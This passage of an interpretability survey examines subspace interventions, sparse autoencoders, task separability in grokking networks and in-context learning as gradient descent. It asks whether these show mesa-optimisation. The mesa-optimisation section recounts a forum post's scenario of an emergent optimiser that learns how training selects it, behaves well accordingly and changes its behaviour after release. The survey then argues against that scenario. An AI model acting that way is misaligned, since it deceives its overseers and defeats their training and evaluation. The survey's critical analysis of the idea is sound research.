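| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 7 dimensions | 0.95 | 16 dimensions | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 | 0.80 | 49 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 17 | 0.99 | 62 | 0.60 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 15 | 1.00 | 67 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 | 15 | 1.00 | 143 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 | 17 | 1.00 | 108 | 0.68 |

The sizes of the paired cores were chosen so that the cores lowered AUC to 0.55 or less on one set of prompts. Results on new prompts are therefore a fairer test, and they show that some of the relevant information lies outside the cores in most models.

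Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicts the final-word core from the repeated-name core in ordinary runs. When Schiffman swapped the repeated-name core between two prompts, this matrix predicted 61–87% of the resulting change at the final word. Another model's matrix, after a fitted change of coordinates, predicted 60% of the change on average, compared with 77% for a model's own matrix and about 0% with mismatched prompts. The matrices were fitted to ordinary runs and still predicted the effect of an intervention, so this is the paper's best evidence that separately trained language models share an internal step as well as their answers.

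### Minimal viable subspaces

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, use a different method to find small subspaces. For a given rank, they use gradient descent to search for the subspace that best preserves the model's original answers when everything outside it is held at an average value. They repeat this at several ranks and call the smallest subspace that works the minimal viable subspace. The search can miss smaller solutions, so the rank it finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

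The task was to judge whether an argument is valid. For example, "If the desk is cool, then it is pink. The desk is pink. Therefore, the desk is cool" is invalid. In the middle layers, two dimensions were enough for Qwen3-8B and one for Gemma-4-12B. Averaged over the two models, accuracy on new arguments was 99% with only the subspace kept and 51% with it removed (chance is 50%). The results were similar when made-up words replaced the English ones. Removing the subspace hardly affected performance on factual questions, word recall or multiplication, but keeping only the subspace made it much worse.

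In Qwen's last tested layer, the subspace apparently just holds the choice between the two permitted replies, "1" and "2". Removing it ruined answers to factual questions with the labels 1 and 2 but not with the labels A and B. In the middle layers, removing it didn't ruin the answers with either set of labels, so the subspace there holds something more specific to the arguments.

The subspace may still hold only the final valid-or-invalid judgement, which fits in one dimension. Linear classifiers could read validity from the activations almost perfectly at around the same layers. The reasoning that produced the judgement could have used many more dimensions earlier on. The study also includes only one trained copy of each model and doesn't test whether the models' subspaces match, so it can't show that separate training runs arrive at the same subspace.

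### Can an intervention give the right answer for the wrong reason?

The simplest example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so only the third carries the signal.

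If we run the network on 1 but replace the part of its hidden vector along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the corresponding part from a run on 5, the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the replacement carries the difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, into the second unit, which is normally inactive. The result can therefore be mistaken for evidence that the network stores its input along this direction.

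Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. Swapping all of one MLP layer's activations between prompts moved the answer slightly the wrong way. Swapping one learned direction in that layer removed 46.7% of the right name's lead, but only 13.5% after they deleted the part of the direction that can't affect the output. Directions in the residual stream, the main vector that every layer reads from and adds to, kept much more of their effect under this check. Makelov and colleagues argue that interventions there are less prone to the problem.

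Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check also rejects good directions. In the copying network, it removes 80% of the effect of the third unit, which does carry the signal. They also point out that the learned direction in GPT-2 Small switched the answer only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the shift in scores matters more than the number of switches, since several components may share one signal. The objection to the check is sound, but the copying example still shows that an intervention can succeed without following the network's usual route.

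How often this happens depends on how the experimenter finds the subspace. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, then trained subspaces to switch the model's choice of pronoun. When most of the planted pathway types were present, 81–100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on individual neurons leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for verb agreement when the search had to avoid the genuine subspace. The paper's detector was less reliable for pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range, so the low figures don't rule those out.

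*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why a learned part of the activations can have a larger effect than all of them. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. Training a subspace to maximise its effect selects such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the subspace to match the effect of the whole, most of the excess disappeared.

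ACE is less exposed to these problems because it builds the core from recorded activations and doesn't choose directions by the result of an intervention. In the copying network it would return (1, 0, 1), the line along which the hidden units vary, rather than the misleading direction. This protection is only partial, since a large model's activations vary at least slightly in nearly every direction. The ablations also create activations the network would not normally produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such activations across a wide range of intervention methods. Minimal viable subspaces come from optimising an intervention, but Kean and Boix-Adsera trained them only to preserve answers, so the damage from removing them is independent evidence.

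### How much does a high canonical correlation show?

Two networks can have highly correlated activations simply because they give the same outputs. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) consider the last activations before the output. If two models give identical probabilities and their activations use every available dimension, an invertible linear map must relate one model's activations to the other's. They also prove that the average canonical correlation must be high when the models' logits are close enough.

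The Markov cores nearly fit this case. All three networks were close to the best possible predictor, and each three-dimensional core contained what its network needed to make its predictions. High correlations were therefore likely regardless of what happened in earlier layers.

Matching accuracy alone does not guarantee that two runs' activations are linearly related. An earlier paper, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025), proved that models can give almost the same probabilities while no linear map comes close to connecting their activations. This can happen when the models disagree about very unlikely outputs, which barely affect the loss. The Markov chain's impossible transitions are outputs of this kind, which may be why the third correlation was lower than the other two.

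Zero is also the wrong baseline. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends comparing similarity scores with those obtained after shuffling which inputs correspond. Schiffman ran related controls on 12 further networks:

| Subspaces compared | First correlation | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, in trained networks | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| ACE, in untrained networks | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
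| ACE, in trained networks | near 1 | near 1 | 0.95 |

The third correlation therefore provides most of the evidence. Schiffman also searched the full activations for the three directions that correlated best between networks. Those directions were neither sufficient nor necessary for the task, so ablations are still needed even when the correlation is high. The single-site indirect-object cores showed real but moderate similarity between language models. After Schiffman removed the effect of known task variables, their first correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.29 with shuffled prompts.

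### The experimenter has to choose the task

ACE needs a set of inputs and a chosen output, and Schiffman lists this as a limitation. ACE can find the subspace behind a behaviour someone has already described, but it can't list a model's behaviours.

The choice of output also limits what ACE can find. If the output is a linear function of the activations, the core can't have more dimensions than the output. In GPT-2 Large, the agreement axis came from the final layer, where this limit applied, so using a single score as the output guaranteed a one-dimensional core. The limit didn't apply one layer earlier, but the second direction there still had only about 1/2,500 of the first one's squared size, so agreement was close to one-dimensional. In all six models, however, the axis lay in the last eighth or so of the layers, where the model may already have identified the subject. A one-dimensional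 core at that depth describes the result of the computation. Finding the steps that led to it would require cores at earlier layers and words, as in the indirect-object experiment.

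## Can the tasks and features that share a subspace be pulled apart?

Tasks and features that share a subspace can often be separated with the right choice of directions. In Xu's three-task networks, every major weight matrix contributes to all three tasks, but removing certain directions from the weights damages one task and leaves the others almost intact.

"Entangled" can mean that several tasks use the same weights, that a computation doesn't split into features with one direction each, or that no choice of coordinates splits it at all. Only the last would make a network impossible to separate into parts, and evidence for the first two doesn't establish the third. For example, suppose a network stores a number x for one task and an unrelated number y for another, and its two hidden units hold x + y and x − y. Both tasks need both units, so deleting either unit ruins both. But x always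 lies along the direction (1, 1) and y along (1, −1), so removing one of those directions erases one number and leaves the other.

### Removing one task at a time

In the three-size study, Xu looked for directions like these in networks that had learned addition, multiplication and x² + y². For each task, Xu found the ten directions in weight space along which the gradients of that task's loss were strongest, and removed the trained weights' components along them. The selectivity index compares the accuracy lost on that task (self-damage) with the average accuracy lost on the other two (collateral damage):

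$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\text{self-damage} - \text{collateral damage}}{\text{self-damage} + \text{collateral damage}}$$

An index of 1 means only the targeted task lost accuracy, and 0 means all tasks lost it equally. The average index was between 0.97 and 1.00 in all 15 combinations of model size and weight decay. Removing addition's ten directions lowered addition's accuracy by 10–35 percentage points and left the other tasks within 1% of their original accuracy. Removing the directions for both addition and multiplication had a similarly small effect on x² + y².

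Because the index is a ratio, it can be high even when accuracy falls only a little. A drop of 10 points on one task and 0.1 on the others gives an index of 0.98. Addition accuracy fell by 10–35 points, but the network still answered most addition problems correctly, whereas guessing would be right 1% of the time. The ten directions therefore contain only part of what the network uses for addition.

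The separate output heads also raise the index. Addition's loss has no gradient in the other tasks' heads, so whatever Xu removed from addition's own head could not damage the other tasks. The tasks are only partly separate in the interior of the shared body, where Xu gives a lower index of 0.65–0.88. At 0.65, the collateral damage is 21% of the self-damage, compared with 1.5% at 0.97.

Xu also measured how much the tasks' gradient subspaces overlap in each layer. The averages were 0.06–0.12, which Xu calls nearly orthogonal without giving a chance level. If the subspaces have ten dimensions and Xu used the same overlap scale as Schiffman, two random subspaces would overlap by about 0.08 (10/128) in a 128-dimensional activation space, but by less than 0.0001 in the space of the 131,072 weights in one layer of the smallest model. Gradients are directions in weight space, so the second figure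 is probably the right comparison. If it is, the tasks' subspaces overlap much more than they would by chance.

Two ten-dimensional subspaces that shared one direction and were otherwise perpendicular would have an overlap of 0.1. The multi-task study contains some evidence for a shared direction. At a weight decay of 1, Xu found cosines of 0.24–0.38 between the gradients of different tasks, compared with 0.77–0.84 within a task. At a weight decay of 0.5, the cosines between tasks were close to zero or negative.

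In the same study, the cosines between the three heads' weights are weak evidence for Xu's conclusion that the tasks use separate readout directions. The cosines were between −0.01 and 0.008, and two unrelated random vectors with as many entries as a head (12,416) typically have a cosine of about 0.009 in magnitude. Two heads could also read the same few directions of the body and still have a cosine near zero, if they assigned those directions to answers differently.

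### Weight space or activation space?

The removal tests removed directions from the weights and didn't edit any activations, so they are evidence that the tasks are separable in weight space. Xu instead describes them as showing that the tasks are separable in activation space but entangled in the weights. The tests also conflict with Xu's claim that the separation is invisible in weight space. The other experiments support the narrower claim that neither SVD of the weight changes nor PCA of the training path finds the task-specific directions.

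Removing any one of the first three trajectory components harmed all three tasks, but that would happen even if the tasks had nothing in common. If three separate networks trained side by side and their weights were treated as one long vector, all three would move away from their starting points at the same time. The main component of the joint path would therefore have entries in all three networks, and removing it would harm them all. A few components could also rebuild all three. Xu takes the recovery of several tasks from the same few components as evidence of "parameter-space superposition", meaning that the algorithms overlap in the weights, but three unconnected networks would show the same recovery.

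The paper on functional modes measures sharing more directly, by comparing how strongly each task's gradients line up with a given direction. With three tasks, the score runs from 1/3 when only one task uses the direction to 1 when all use it equally. In multi-task networks, Xu found scores of 0.8–0.9 for the leading directions of recent updates and 0.3–0.5 for the directions below them. Task-specific directions therefore exist, but they account for less of the movement, so a method that ranks directions by movement puts them last.

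### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Its encoder computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of h, called a latent, is the strength of one direction. The decoder adds the directions back up to get x̂ = W_d h + b_d. Training minimises the squared error ‖x̂ − x‖² plus λ times the sum of the latents, and this penalty keeps most of them at zero. The hope is that each latent will then stand for one recognisable feature.

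Xu trained such autoencoders on the networks that add marked numbers. Three to five latents out of several hundred correlated strongly with the number of markers or their positions. Setting those latents to zero barely lowered accuracy, whether early, midway or late in training. Xu concludes that these latents capture side information, and that the addition itself is distributed across the execution manifold and can't be split into sparse features.

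There are several other possible explanations:

- Xu picked latents that tracked the markers. Latents that tracked the marked values or their sum may have gone untested.
- The paper reports no reconstruction error, so the autoencoder may have missed whatever the network relies on. It doesn't compare the result with deleting random latents either.
- The network may hold spare copies. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found that recurrent networks trained on modular addition tolerated the loss of any single frequency but failed badly as more were removed.
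- The autoencoder may have spread one feature over many latents.

The last explanation is especially plausible for arithmetic, where networks tend to store numbers on circles. Suppose the activations are points on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, are enough to reconstruct every point, and the latents for a point add up to 1.27 on average. Using eight evenly spaced latents reduces that average to 1.05, which lowers the penalty. Each latent is then active only for nearby points, so deleting one doesn't affect three quarters of the circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* found in practice that autoencoders trained on a plain circle could slightly lower their loss by "tiling" it with more latents, each active less often.

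*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) warns that an autoencoder which uses its latents this way may fail to learn rarer features.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found a similar problem in language models. Their autoencoders often represented a curved feature with a redundant mixture of narrow and broad latents, which they say helps explain why changing a single latent often has a weak or erratic effect. In a synthetic test, they recovered the original shapes by grouping latents that tended to be active together or to exclude each other. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that accurate reconstruction requires some splitting when a feature has more dimensions than the number of latents allowed to be active at once. It proposes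 applying the sparsity penalty to groups of latents. Deleting groups of latents would also be a fairer test of Xu's networks.

Xu's later autoencoder test had better controls. It used 512 latents, of which 32 could be active at once, to check whether the three leading update directions affected the same latents. The 20 most affected latents overlapped by 25–60% between directions, far above the 2% expected from random draws. But random directions in weight space gave average overlaps of 30–83%, so the result is not evidence that the update directions share features.

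### Describing directions by the inputs they affect

In the same paper, Xu searched for periodic patterns by nudging the weights along the leading update directions. This changed the activations along about 40 of their 128 dimensions, but the size of the change often followed a simple pattern across the inputs. Xu calls a direction that produces such a pattern a functional mode.

The pattern appears only if you group the pairs by the right quantity, which for multiplication is the sum of their discrete logarithms. The discrete logarithm of a non-zero number is the exponent that turns a fixed base into that number. Modulo 7 with base 3, the logarithms of 2 and 4 happen to be 2 and 4. They add up to 6, and 3⁶ and 2 × 4 both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

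| Operation modulo 97 | Pairs grouped by | Strongest frequency's share, leading directions | Lower directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | sum | 16–40%, at frequency 25 or 26 | 12–18% |
| a × b | sum of discrete logarithms | up to 32%, at frequency 29 | – |
| a − b | difference | about 16%, at frequencies 6, 16 and 32 | about 16% |
| a² + b² | five different bases tried | 10–15%, none dominant | similar |

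Xu's baseline for these shares, an even share of 2.1%, is too low because each figure is the largest of 48. In pure noise, the largest share would average about 9%. The shares for the best addition and multiplication directions are well above that, while those for a² + b² are barely above it. Xu acknowledges that subtraction shows no separation between leading and lower directions.

The strongest evidence comes from switching to a logarithmic basis, which raised the share for multiplication's first direction from 5% to 32% and cut the shares for addition to 20–30% of their previous values. Changing the basis would not affect noise in this way.

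Xu also suggests that the network builds a² + b² out of addition and multiplication, since a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab. Waves in the sum and in the logarithms together explained only 3–4% of the variance in the activation changes for this task, and adding products of the two kinds of wave raised this to 15–16%. Xu says the products help specifically with a² + b², but they also raised the explained variance for addition and multiplication by about 10 percentage points, so the improvement is weak evidence that the network builds a² + b² this way.

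In a network that learned all three tasks, the leading directions for a² + b² had a stronger component at frequency 26, which dominated addition. Xu takes this as evidence that the network reuses part of addition. However, the updates and activations in this test come from the shared body, which was also learning addition, so frequency 26 could appear there even if a² + b² doesn't depend on it. Removing frequency 26 from the activations and testing a² + b² would show whether it does.

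### Features that need more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be an example of the first kind, and breeds of dog of the second. A circle can't be split in either way, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and both coordinates are active almost everywhere on it.

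"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looked for irreducible features by grouping autoencoder latents that point in similar directions. In GPT-2, it found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. To test whether models use such circles, it gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". In the early layers, moving the day's position on the circle and setting everything else to its average changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 had the circles too but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

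Engels and colleagues point out that their definition is purely statistical. In modular addition, a number's position on the circle at one frequency fixes its position at every other frequency, so the circles are completely dependent and the independence test can't separate them. Yet the network processes the frequencies largely separately, and an experimenter can delete one and keep the rest. Whether features can be separated therefore depends on how the network uses them as well as on how they vary together.

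### Networks that learn separate beliefs

Work on hidden Markov processes gives a clearer condition for splitting without loss. In such a process, a hidden state changes at random and produces the visible symbols. The best predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, which is called its belief.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five such processes at once, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and merged their outputs into a single symbol. A joint belief about all five needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need two each, or ten in total. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations, and each process had its own plane, nearly perpendicular to the others. A network with 480 activation dimensions gave the same result, even though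 it had enough room for the joint belief.

Keeping a separate belief about each process loses no information if the processes are independent once you know the symbols. But if two hidden coins always match, a belief of 50% heads for each coin misses the fact that they match. Shai and colleagues created such dependence by sometimes replacing the symbol with a random one. A symbol that looks unlikely for one process is then more likely to be random, which makes it weaker evidence about the others. The networks still learned a representation with about ten dimensions first, within hundreds of steps, and added dimensions later when there was enough noise. Shai and colleagues see this as a built-in preference for factoring. Gradient descent may also learn separate beliefs first because they bring most of the improvement in prediction.

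Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended this to pairs of agents that respond to each other. They also intervened on the network, replacing the part of its activations that held the belief about one agent with a belief taken from another sequence. This moved the network's predictions roughly 98% of the way to those of an ideal predictor with the new belief, although some of the processes they tried could not be steered this way.

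Hiding one agent's actions made the beliefs harder to split. In theory, the belief needed 8 dimensions when both agents' actions were visible and about 22 when one agent's were hidden. The trained networks needed an average of 16 and 27 dimensions, respectively, to cover 95% of the variance. Networks trained with one agent's actions hidden needed more dimensions in all ten comparisons, so Ehrlich and colleagues conclude that leaving out part of the data can make a network's representation more complex.

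In these experiments, different processes can be separated from each other, but a single process can't be split into smaller parts. Similarly, the frequencies in modular addition can be separated from each other but not split into single directions. Separation also fails when the parts are linked in the data, and an experimenter can miss a real split by ranking directions by size or using the wrong basis.

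There is a mathematical reason to expect that at least addition and multiplication can be separated in Xu's three-task networks. Addition uses waves in the numbers themselves, and multiplication uses waves in their logarithms. Modulo 97, the correlation between any addition wave and any multiplication wave is at most about 0.2. If the shared body stores both kinds, removing the addition waves from its activations should ruin addition and leave multiplication mostly intact. Xu's removal tests edited the weights instead, so they don't show whether this would happen.

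## Is any of this evidence of mesa-optimisation?

The grokking results are not evidence of mesa-optimisation, because the grokked network that researchers understand best just evaluates a formula. The best evidence that a trained network can run an optimisation process comes from other experiments, in which transformers fit a small model to the examples in their input. Researchers disagree about whether those networks meet the 2019 definition.

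### The addition circuit is a formula

Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search for possibilities that score well on an explicitly represented objective. The network that learned modular addition turns two numbers into angles, adds the angles and scores each possible answer. It does the same multiplications in the same order for every pair of numbers, and no part of it generates an answer, tests it and then searches for a better one.

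In its last step, the network scores all 113 answers and predicts the one with the highest score. This looks a little like a search, but each score comes directly from the formula cos(w(a+b−c)), and no score affects any other. All classifiers end by picking the highest score, including the image classifiers that Hubinger and colleagues say are generally not optimisers. The network doesn't represent an objective either. The formula peaks at the right answer because training set the weights that way, and the network contains no separate standard of correctness that an experimenter could edit.

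The main papers on subspaces don't claim to have found an optimiser. Schiffman suggests that algorithmic cores may be "internal world models", because some of them mirror the process that generated the data, and cites the good regulator theorem in support. This result from control theory holds that a system that regulates its environment well must contain a model of it. It doesn't imply that a system containing a model regulates anything. A weather forecast relies on a model of the atmosphere without regulating it, and a core that mirrors a Markov chain may likewise be only a model.

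Some of Xu's wording is easier to misread as evidence of mesa-optimisation. In the paper on execution manifolds, Xu suggests that a network's spare dimensions allow "parallel exploration" of several candidate solutions. The candidates are settings of the weights, and the exploration happens during training, so this is a hypothesis about the base optimiser. In the three-size study, Xu calls the leading trajectory components a "control signal" and compares them to the blueprint of a building. But the finished network doesn't use these components to compute its answers.

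### The argument from grokking to an optimiser

A forum post, *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, argues that grokking suggests how a powerful optimiser could suddenly emerge in a trained model. It imagines an agent that has memorised a very complex optimal policy, meaning the best action in each situation, and then keeps training. A circuit that notices regularities and makes plans could be much simpler than the memorised policy. At first its plans might match the policy only in easy situations, but using it there would still make the network simpler if

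$$\text{complexity of the memorised actions} > \text{complexity of the optimiser} + \text{complexity of saying when to use it}.$$

For example, suppose that each memorised action adds 10 units of complexity to the network, the optimiser adds 300, and the rule for when to use it adds 20. If the optimiser can handle 25 situations, it replaces 250 units with 320, so memorising is simpler. If it can handle 40, it replaces 400 units with 320, and the network gets simpler. Once the optimiser is in place, each further situation it handles removes up to another 10 units. This is one way that a gradual pressure towards simplicity could make the optimiser take over suddenly.

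Training would test this optimiser only in situations that come up during training, as with the agent that pursued red things instead of doors. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) extends this worry to any flexible model trained by gradient descent. The forum post adds a scenario in which the optimiser works out how training selects it, behaves accordingly, and changes its behaviour after release. The grokking experiments have no bearing on that scenario, because nothing in a modular-addition network could work out how training selects it.

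Grokking supports the first half of the argument, that a compact general procedure can replace memorised answers, but it doesn't show what kind of procedure that will be. In the post's imagined example, an AI memorises the night skies of many star systems, then replaces the memories with epicycles and later with Kepler's laws. Those laws are formulas for orbits, so the AI groks astronomy without becoming an optimiser. The post's two real examples, the Fourier algorithm for addition and the induction head, aren't planners either.

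The argument works only if an optimiser is the general solution that training penalises least. *Institutional AI* (2026) points out that an optimiser can have very low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces its behaviour. But weight decay penalises the squared size of the weights, not program length. A search can be written as a short program because a few lines of code can run thousands of times. A transformer can't loop within a single forward pass, so each repetition needs its own layer with its own weights. The one- and two-layer transformers in most grokking experiments have almost no room for a search of any length.

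*Institutional AI* also argues that tasks that require planning favour internal search. Modular addition has a short formula, so search wouldn't help. Finding routes through unfamiliar mazes would be a better test, because no simple formula gives the answer and memorised routes wouldn't generalise.

LawrenceC, a commenter on the post, doesn't think that the grokking work provides a mechanism for optimisers, because grokking set-ups differ materially from how developers train language models. LawrenceC's more general lesson is that simple solutions that generalise often exist, but many parts of the network have to fit together before they work, and regularisation favours them once there is enough data. LawrenceC also notes that nearly all the other forum arguments that an optimiser would be simpler than a memoriser seem to predate this research. Grokking doesn't help decide whether an optimiser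 would be simpler than the alternatives.

### How an attention layer can take a gradient step

In-context learning means learning from examples in the input while the network's weights stay fixed. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) showed that one layer of linear attention can do this by matching a step of gradient descent. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

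Suppose the input contains example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a query x_q, and the task is to predict the answer to the query. A simple model predicts y = wx, and its loss on the examples is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2.$$

The gradient is −Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ. Starting from w = 0, one step of size η therefore gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for the query becomes

$$\eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_q).$$

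In linear attention, each example supplies a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, the current position supplies a query vector q, and the output is Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q). If the weights set kᵢ = xᵢ, vᵢ = ηyᵢ and q = x_q, this output equals the prediction above. The layer computes the prediction that the updated w would give for the query, without computing w separately.

Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.1, and a query of 3. The right answer is 6, because y = 2x fits both pairs.

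| Step | w | Remaining errors on the two pairs | Prediction for 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 and 2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

The first step adds 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1 to w. The second adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = 0.5, because it uses the remaining errors, 1 and 2, instead of the original answers, 2 and 4. Each step halves the distance between w and its correct value, 2. The first layer can compute the remaining errors by subtracting its predictions for the examples from the answers, and the next layer can then repeat the same operation.

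In the later paper on mesa-optimisation, von Oswald and colleagues extended this to predicting sequences, where each item is the answer for the one before it, so the layer needs both in the same vector. Each position also receives information only from earlier positions, so stacking copies of the layer no longer gives exact gradient descent.

They therefore constructed another method for deeper networks. Most of the layers rescale the query so that a single gradient step at the end gives nearly the best fit. In the example, ignoring a small regularisation term, the rescaled query is 3 / (1² + 2²) = 3/5 = 0.6. One step of size 1 then gives 0.6 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 6. Linear attention can't divide by 5 directly, but it can approach 0.6 by repeated multiplication and addition, for example through 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525. Stopping at those values gives predictions of 3.0, 4.5 and 5.25, the same as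 in the table. So we can't always tell from a network's predictions which of the two methods it uses.

### What the trained networks do

Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to predict sequences in which each item is the previous one multiplied by a fixed matrix, plus some noise. Each sequence had its own random matrix, so memorising one would not have helped. In harder versions, the network saw only part of each item, or the rule included a non-linear function.

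The evidence is strongest for a single layer of linear attention. After training, its weights had the pattern that the construction requires, and its loss matched that of one gradient step with the best step size and starting point. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises theoretical support from Ahn and colleagues, who found that the best simplified linear transformer for regression takes one preconditioned gradient step, which rescales some directions more than others.

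In a model with six layers of linear attention, von Oswald and colleagues could replace the 3,200 weights of each attention head with 16 numbers and lose almost no accuracy. This shows that the algorithm is simple, but they found the compressed version hard to interpret as optimisation. They therefore used linear probes, which are linear regressions that predict a quantity from the activations. The probes predicted both the next item in the sequence and the rescaled query more accurately at each successive layer.

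Decoding the next item with a probe is weak evidence, because this would probably work on any network that computes its answer over several layers. The rescaled query is more specific to the proposed algorithm. But a probe shows only that the activations contain a quantity, and later layers may not use it.

Standard transformers with softmax attention and feed-forward blocks gave similar results. The first layer learned to copy the previous item into the current position, which creates the pairs that the method needs. When von Oswald and colleagues replaced a later softmax layer with a linear one trained to imitate it, the loss barely changed, as long as the items had enough dimensions. The error of a transformer with three or seven layers also fell with sequence length almost exactly as it did for three or seven steps of their algorithm. They had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not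 to imitate the transformer, so the match didn't come from fitting one to the other.

The results also count against one rival explanation, the induction head, which copies what followed the input closest to the query. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a query of 3, an induction head would answer 4 instead of 6. Copying gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows, because close matches become rare, whereas the transformers' later layers became more like linear attention.

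Finally, von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained transformers a task they had never seen, ordinary regression with the pairs laid out one after another. The error fell with more examples but was still higher than the best possible. This happened because the first layer's copying pairs every item with the next one. If the input is 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, the network also treats (2, 2) and (4, 3) as examples. The best line through the origin for all four pairs predicts 3.12 for the query instead of 6. In the actual tests, the false pairs were random and did less damage. An ordinary least-squares fit to the same pairs made similar errors, and adding a trained separator between examples improved the transformers' results. These errors follow from the proposed mechanism, so they are good evidence for some form of least-squares fitting, but they don't show how the layers carry out the fit.

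Von Oswald and colleagues also designed a "mesa-layer", which solves the least-squares problem exactly in one step. *MesaNet* (2025) used such layers in language models, and these models consistently had the best or second-best average score on tests of recalling information from the input. People built the optimiser into these networks, so the networks' success isn't evidence that ordinary training produces one.

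### Other algorithms that could explain the results

Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, review several other explanations of in-context learning. Transformers might use a faster method that resembles Newton's, use Bayesian reasoning to infer which task the examples come from, or average the examples' answers, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query. They think the mechanism probably depends on the network's size, architecture and training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise concludes that in-context learning is algorithmic, but that the training distribution shapes the algorithm.

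Later papers add other gradient methods. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes kernel gradient descent for classification, *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proposes gradient descent with normalised steps, and *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) proposes mirror descent. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) examines a direct formula for the answer, which involves a division, and points out that gradient descent performs the same division implicitly through repeated multiplication and addition. So "the network runs gradient descent" and "the network evaluates a formula" can describe the same calculation.

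*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) describes a different algorithm. Each layer of the transformer collects a few summary numbers from the examples, and the feed-forward blocks use the results from earlier layers to determine what to collect next. This helps only if the earlier results change which numbers are worth collecting. When the hidden rule behind the examples came from a Gaussian distribution, they never did, and one wide layer was as good as several narrow ones.

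The result changed when the possible rules formed a tree. A tree with three levels of branching has seven branching points, but each rule depends on only three of them. A deep network can check the first point, use the outcome to select a branch, and then check only the next point on that path, whereas a single layer has to fix all its measurements in advance. Trained transformers behaved as the theory predicted. Raj and Reddy also altered the intermediate summaries and confirmed that these control what later layers collect.

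This is closer to a search than anything in the addition circuit, because each step depends on the result of the last. But the network is narrowing down hypotheses about its data, and Raj and Reddy don't identify an explicit objective inside it. Training selected the sequence of questions because it lowers the prediction error, much as training selected the frequencies for modular addition.

Applying any of this to language models requires further assumptions. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a forum post, asks how a language model would infer from an ordinary prompt which loss to minimise, how it would represent the small model in its activations, and which prompts would trigger the process. In the regression experiments, the loss is the same for every input, so the network does not have to infer it. In a comment on the forum post *Paper: Transformers learn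 in-context by gradient descent*, the original paper's first author said that the paper's claims cover only the simple problems in the study.

### Does fitting the context count?

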